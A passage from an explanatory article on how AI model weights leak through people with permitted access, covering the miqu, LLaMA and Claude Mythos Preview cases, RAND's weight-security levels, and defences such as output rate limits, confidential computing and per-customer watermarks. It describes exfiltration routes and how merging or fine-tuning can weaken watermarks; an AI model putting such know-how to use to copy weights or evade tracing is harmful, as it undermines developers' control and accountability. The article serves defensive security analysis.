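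This time, Mistral chose the licence terms. It had released Mistral Large 3 and Small 4 under Apache 2.0, but The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning and code into one* reported that Medium 3.5 has a modified MIT licence with exceptions for high-revenue companies. Mistral can therefore give the model to hobbyists and still seek payment from large companies. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Mistral also published the weights of its flagship, the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026.

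The leak seems to have done Mistral little lasting commercial harm. The company now gives away far better models than miqu, and in September 2026 *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral may still have lost some sales in early 2024 to people who used miqu instead of paying for Mistral Medium, but it has published no figures on this. A company that earned most of its money from one secret model would have had much more to lose. Mistral's leaked model was already out of date, and its business included giving weights away.

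## How weights leak through people with permitted access

If Mensch's account is right, miqu was an insider leak, meaning that the person responsible already had permission to use the file or the system that held it.

### From Mistral to Hugging Face

Mensch's statement covers only part of the route that the files took.

| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Mistral gave the customer a copy of the weights | Mensch said Mistral had distributed the model, and an employee with only API access would have had no weights to leak |
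| The customer kept the copy on systems it controlled | Inferred; Mistral could instead have installed it on a cloud account that both companies used |
| An employee could copy the file | Follows from Mensch's statement, though he did not say whether the employee needed this access for work |
| Someone uploaded it to Hugging Face | miqudev's repository; Mensch did not say whether miqudev was the employee |

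The upload needed only a free account and a few hours, and nobody could reverse it once other people had downloaded the files. To prevent the leak, a control would have had to work while the model was still inside the customer's company. The customer could have looked for unusually large transfers, but a company that works with AI models routinely moves files of tens of gigabytes.

### Why a customer would want its own copy

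A bank or hospital may hold records that it is forbidden or unwilling to send to an outside company. With its own copy of a model, it can process them on its own machines. It can also train the model on its own data, keep working when the developer's servers are down, and continue using a version the developer has retired.

A developer that gives a customer its model's weights loses the control that an API provides, and the model is only as secure as the customer's systems, however well the developer protects its own. If several customers have the weights, a leak at any one of them can expose the model.

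Mistral may also have handed over the files to save time. Mensch wrote that the aim was to start work quickly, and Mistral did not open its API to the public until December 2023, more than two months after it finished pretraining the model. If the customer received the model before the API opened, sending the files may have been the fastest option.

### LLaMA and Claude Mythos Preview

Meta had a similar leak a year earlier. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and were approved. About a week later, in early March, an anonymous user posted a torrent link to them on 4chan. Researchers needed the weights because many experiments require looking inside a model or retraining it. Meta was supplying people at many institutions, while Mistral supplied "a few selected customers". PromptRiskDB's *Model weight leak*, an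 entry in a database of AI risks, notes that as more people gain access, a leak becomes more likely and its source harder to identify.

Meta could not recall LLaMA's leaked weights either, because they had spread by torrent. People who download a torrent fetch pieces of the file from one another's computers, so there is no single copy for a website to delete.

In the third case, people gained access to a model but, as far as anyone has reported, not to its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and restricted it to selected organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and one unnamed person, reported that a handful of users in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that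 one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group combined the contractor's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which had leaked from the AI training company Mercor, and guessed where the model was hosted. It reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model through an outside vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* noted that it was unclear which vendor was involved. The investigation was still open in April, and VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether the group still had access.

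| Case | Who had permission | What escaped | Could the developer stop further use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Approved researchers | Weights | No |
| miqu, January 2024 | A customer and at least one of its employees | Quantized weights | No |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor working for Anthropic | Use of the model | Yes, once it knew which access to close |

This is a large advantage of API access, but it depends on the developer noticing the problem. The group could still use Mythos Preview when Bloomberg published its report, and cutting off access would not have erased any answers the group had saved. But nobody outside the group could download the model and build on it, as hundreds of people did with miqu and LLaMA.

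### RAND's study of weight security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, also mentions the miqu leak. Its introduction refers to "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of one of the best models of its time. The footnote cites an article on LLaMA and the VentureBeat report on miqu, but RAND does not specify which case is arguable. It could be either, because LLaMA and miqu were among the best models people could download, but some companies had stronger private ones.

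RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and the others included six government national-security staff and two specialists in insider threats. RAND then listed 38 ways to steal weights and, with the experts' help, scored how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. It also defined five security levels, one for each class. The levels are based mostly on expert judgement, because few thefts of weights are known. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 and disagreed much more about levels 4 and 5.

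Of the 38 routes, the miqu leak best fits "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". Strong protection for the original files does not protect such copies. In one of RAND's examples, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street in 2017. It held details of security patrols and of plans for protecting the Queen.

| Level | Meant to stop | Rules on insiders | Rules on copies |
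| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees have access, and the company logs it | Employees keep sensitive data on company systems |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Not designed to stop insiders | Servers only, no laptops; the company tracks copies on its network |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Background checks; even authorised users cannot read the weights freely | A few central locations; several people must approve a new copy |
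| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Stricter vetting and some monitoring of staff | Outside parties never get access; weights stay encrypted during use where possible |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised physical access for everyone | An isolated network or specially built hardware |

RAND considered level 5 impossible at the time. Mistral's arrangement, as far as Mensch described it, would probably have failed to meet level 2. At that level, RAND recommends that nobody be able to turn the weights into an ordinary file on an ordinary disk, and miqudev evidently had such a file. At level 3, RAND allows at most 20 people to copy the weights and gives outside services no access to them.

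That seems to rule out customers having their own copies, but RAND also lists "on-premises deployment", in which another organisation runs the model independently, among the settings developers need to protect. A developer could reconcile the two only by supplying a sealed system that the customer can use but not open.

Mistral did not necessarily need to meet level 3, because RAND limited its study to models whose weights are critical to protect, such as those that could endanger the public. Mistral was sharing an old model "quite openly", and the leak did little visible harm. Sharing a model with the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview in the same way would be much riskier.

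Some of RAND's advice is now common practice, though outsiders can't easily judge how much. A later RAND report, on protecting the ideas behind AI models rather than their weights, suggested that most leading developers might already follow many of its lower-level measures. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, similar to a measure RAND proposes at levels 3 and 4.

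### Which defences would have helped?

Offering the model only through an API would have prevented the leak, but some customers would have refused to send their data to Mistral. Developers have tried to make API access easier to accept. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, which means that the developer does not keep the customer's questions and answers after processing them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). This may satisfy a company that worries about stored records, but not one that cannot let the data leave its building.

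**Fewer copies and readers.** Suppose each person who can copy a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With n such people, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^n

which is about 9.5% for 100 people and 1% for 10. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, but for any small risk per person, cutting the number of readers by nine-tenths cuts the total risk by nearly as much. Mistral could have supplied fewer customers or asked each to name the few employees who needed the file. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to take this. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

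A company can also let people work with the weights without letting them take a copy. RAND suggests running researchers' code on a protected server that sends out no more than 400 KB an hour. At that rate, copying a 1 TB model would take 285 years, and copying miqu's smallest file would take a little over seven years.

RAND's more generous version works less well for a model of miqu's size. It allows each researcher 1 GB of output a month and limits the number of accounts to, for example, 50. Together, those accounts could send out 50 GB in a month, enough for the largest of miqudev's three files, while a 1 TB model would take 20 months. RAND had very large models in mind, and warns that the method may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. It also advises companies to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits per weight. The miqu leak supports this advice, since even the 3-bit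 file was usable.

**Confidential computing.** This is the most promising way to let a customer run a model on its own machines without being able to copy it. The weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor:

1. The protected area creates a pair of keys. It gives the developer the key that encrypts and never releases the one that decrypts.
2. The developer checks a signed report from the chip, which identifies the program running there, and encrypts the weights for that chip.
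3. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model and sends out only its answers.

An employee could still copy the encrypted file, but could not run it anywhere else. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step. RAND also wrote that the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024, and that the versions for graphics processors did not protect against physical attacks. That weakness matters more when the customer owns the machine and can open it. Mistral supplied its customers before mid-2024, so it could hardly have relied on this method. It would also have had to approve in advance any program a customer wanted to use to train the model further.

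**Contracts.** Mistral has not published its terms with the customer. A contract could have required the customer to limit and log access, delete the files after a trial, and pay damages for a leak. Such terms would have given the customer a reason to be careful, but the employee might never have read them. RAND recommends making staff aware of the consequences of a leak, and writes that having them sign a statement seems to improve compliance. This might well have worked on someone who was "over-enthusiastic", if that is a fair description, but it would do less to stop someone who expected to remain anonymous.

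### Watermarks that identify the customer

A developer can trace a leak by giving each customer a copy with a different watermark and recording who received which. If a copy appears online, the developer checks it for each recorded watermark.

A developer can make each customer's copy identifiable by changing the weights slightly. The developer picks 10,000 weights and, for each customer, a random pattern of pluses and minuses. It raises a weight by 0.0003 where the pattern has a plus and lowers it by 0.0003 where it has a minus. To test a leaked copy against a customer's pattern, it subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones, reverses the sign of the difference wherever the pattern has a minus, and takes the average. The average should be about 0.0003 for the customer whose copy leaked and about zero for the others.

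Such a mark can survive quantization. If the levels are 0.01 apart, most of the marked weights round to the same value as before, but a few are so close to the boundary between two levels that the mark moves them to the next level, and on average these make up for the rest. The rounding error on a single weight is typically about 0.003, ten times the size of the mark. Averaged over 10,000 weights, the error shrinks by a factor of 100 to about 0.00003, a tenth the size of the mark.

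This example illustrates the principle, but Mistral has not published its own method and may have done something quite different, such as training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. Mensch described the leaked version as both quantised and watermarked, which is weak evidence that the mark survived compression. But he may have known only that Mistral had marked every copy, without having found the mark in miqudev's files.

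A mark in the weights is less likely to survive later changes to the model. Averaging a marked model equally with an unmarked one halves the mark and adds noise from the second model's weights. Fine-tuning also adds noise, and people often quantize the result again. *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, for instance, lists 2- to 5-bit versions on Hugging Face of Senku, Shinoji Research's fine-tune of 152334H's conversion. A mark might survive better in miqu-1-103b because, as *miqu 1 103b GGUF* shows, the larger model consists entirely of layers from the conversion, though this file is also quantized.

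A related type of watermark affects the text a model writes. The model slightly favours certain words according to a secret rule, and anyone who knows the rule can test whether a text came from the model. When the weights are public, developers have to train this preference into the model itself. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) points out that people can accidentally remove such a watermark by merging the model with another, and proposes a training method designed to make it survive. The paper tests merges with several fine-tuned models, repeated merges and three ways of combining weights, including SLERP, which sophosympatheia used for Midnight-Miqu. Merging a watermarked model with its unmarked original was a good approximation of the worst case. To trace a leak with this kind of watermark, a developer would need a separate rule for each customer.

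Mistral could examine miqudev's original files, which stayed online, to find out whose copy had leaked, so the mark had to survive only the compression. A mark that also survived merging would help a developer show that someone had built a product on a leaked model without admitting it, but the makers of Senku and Midnight-Miqu said openly what they had used.

Even a perfect watermark would not have stopped the upload, because a developer can read it only after finding a leaked copy. A watermark can discourage leaks if people know about it beforehand, but there is no public evidence that the employee knew about one. A mark unique to each customer identifies only the company whose copy leaked. To find the employee, Mistral would have needed the customer's access logs, a confession, or a separately marked copy for each person with access.
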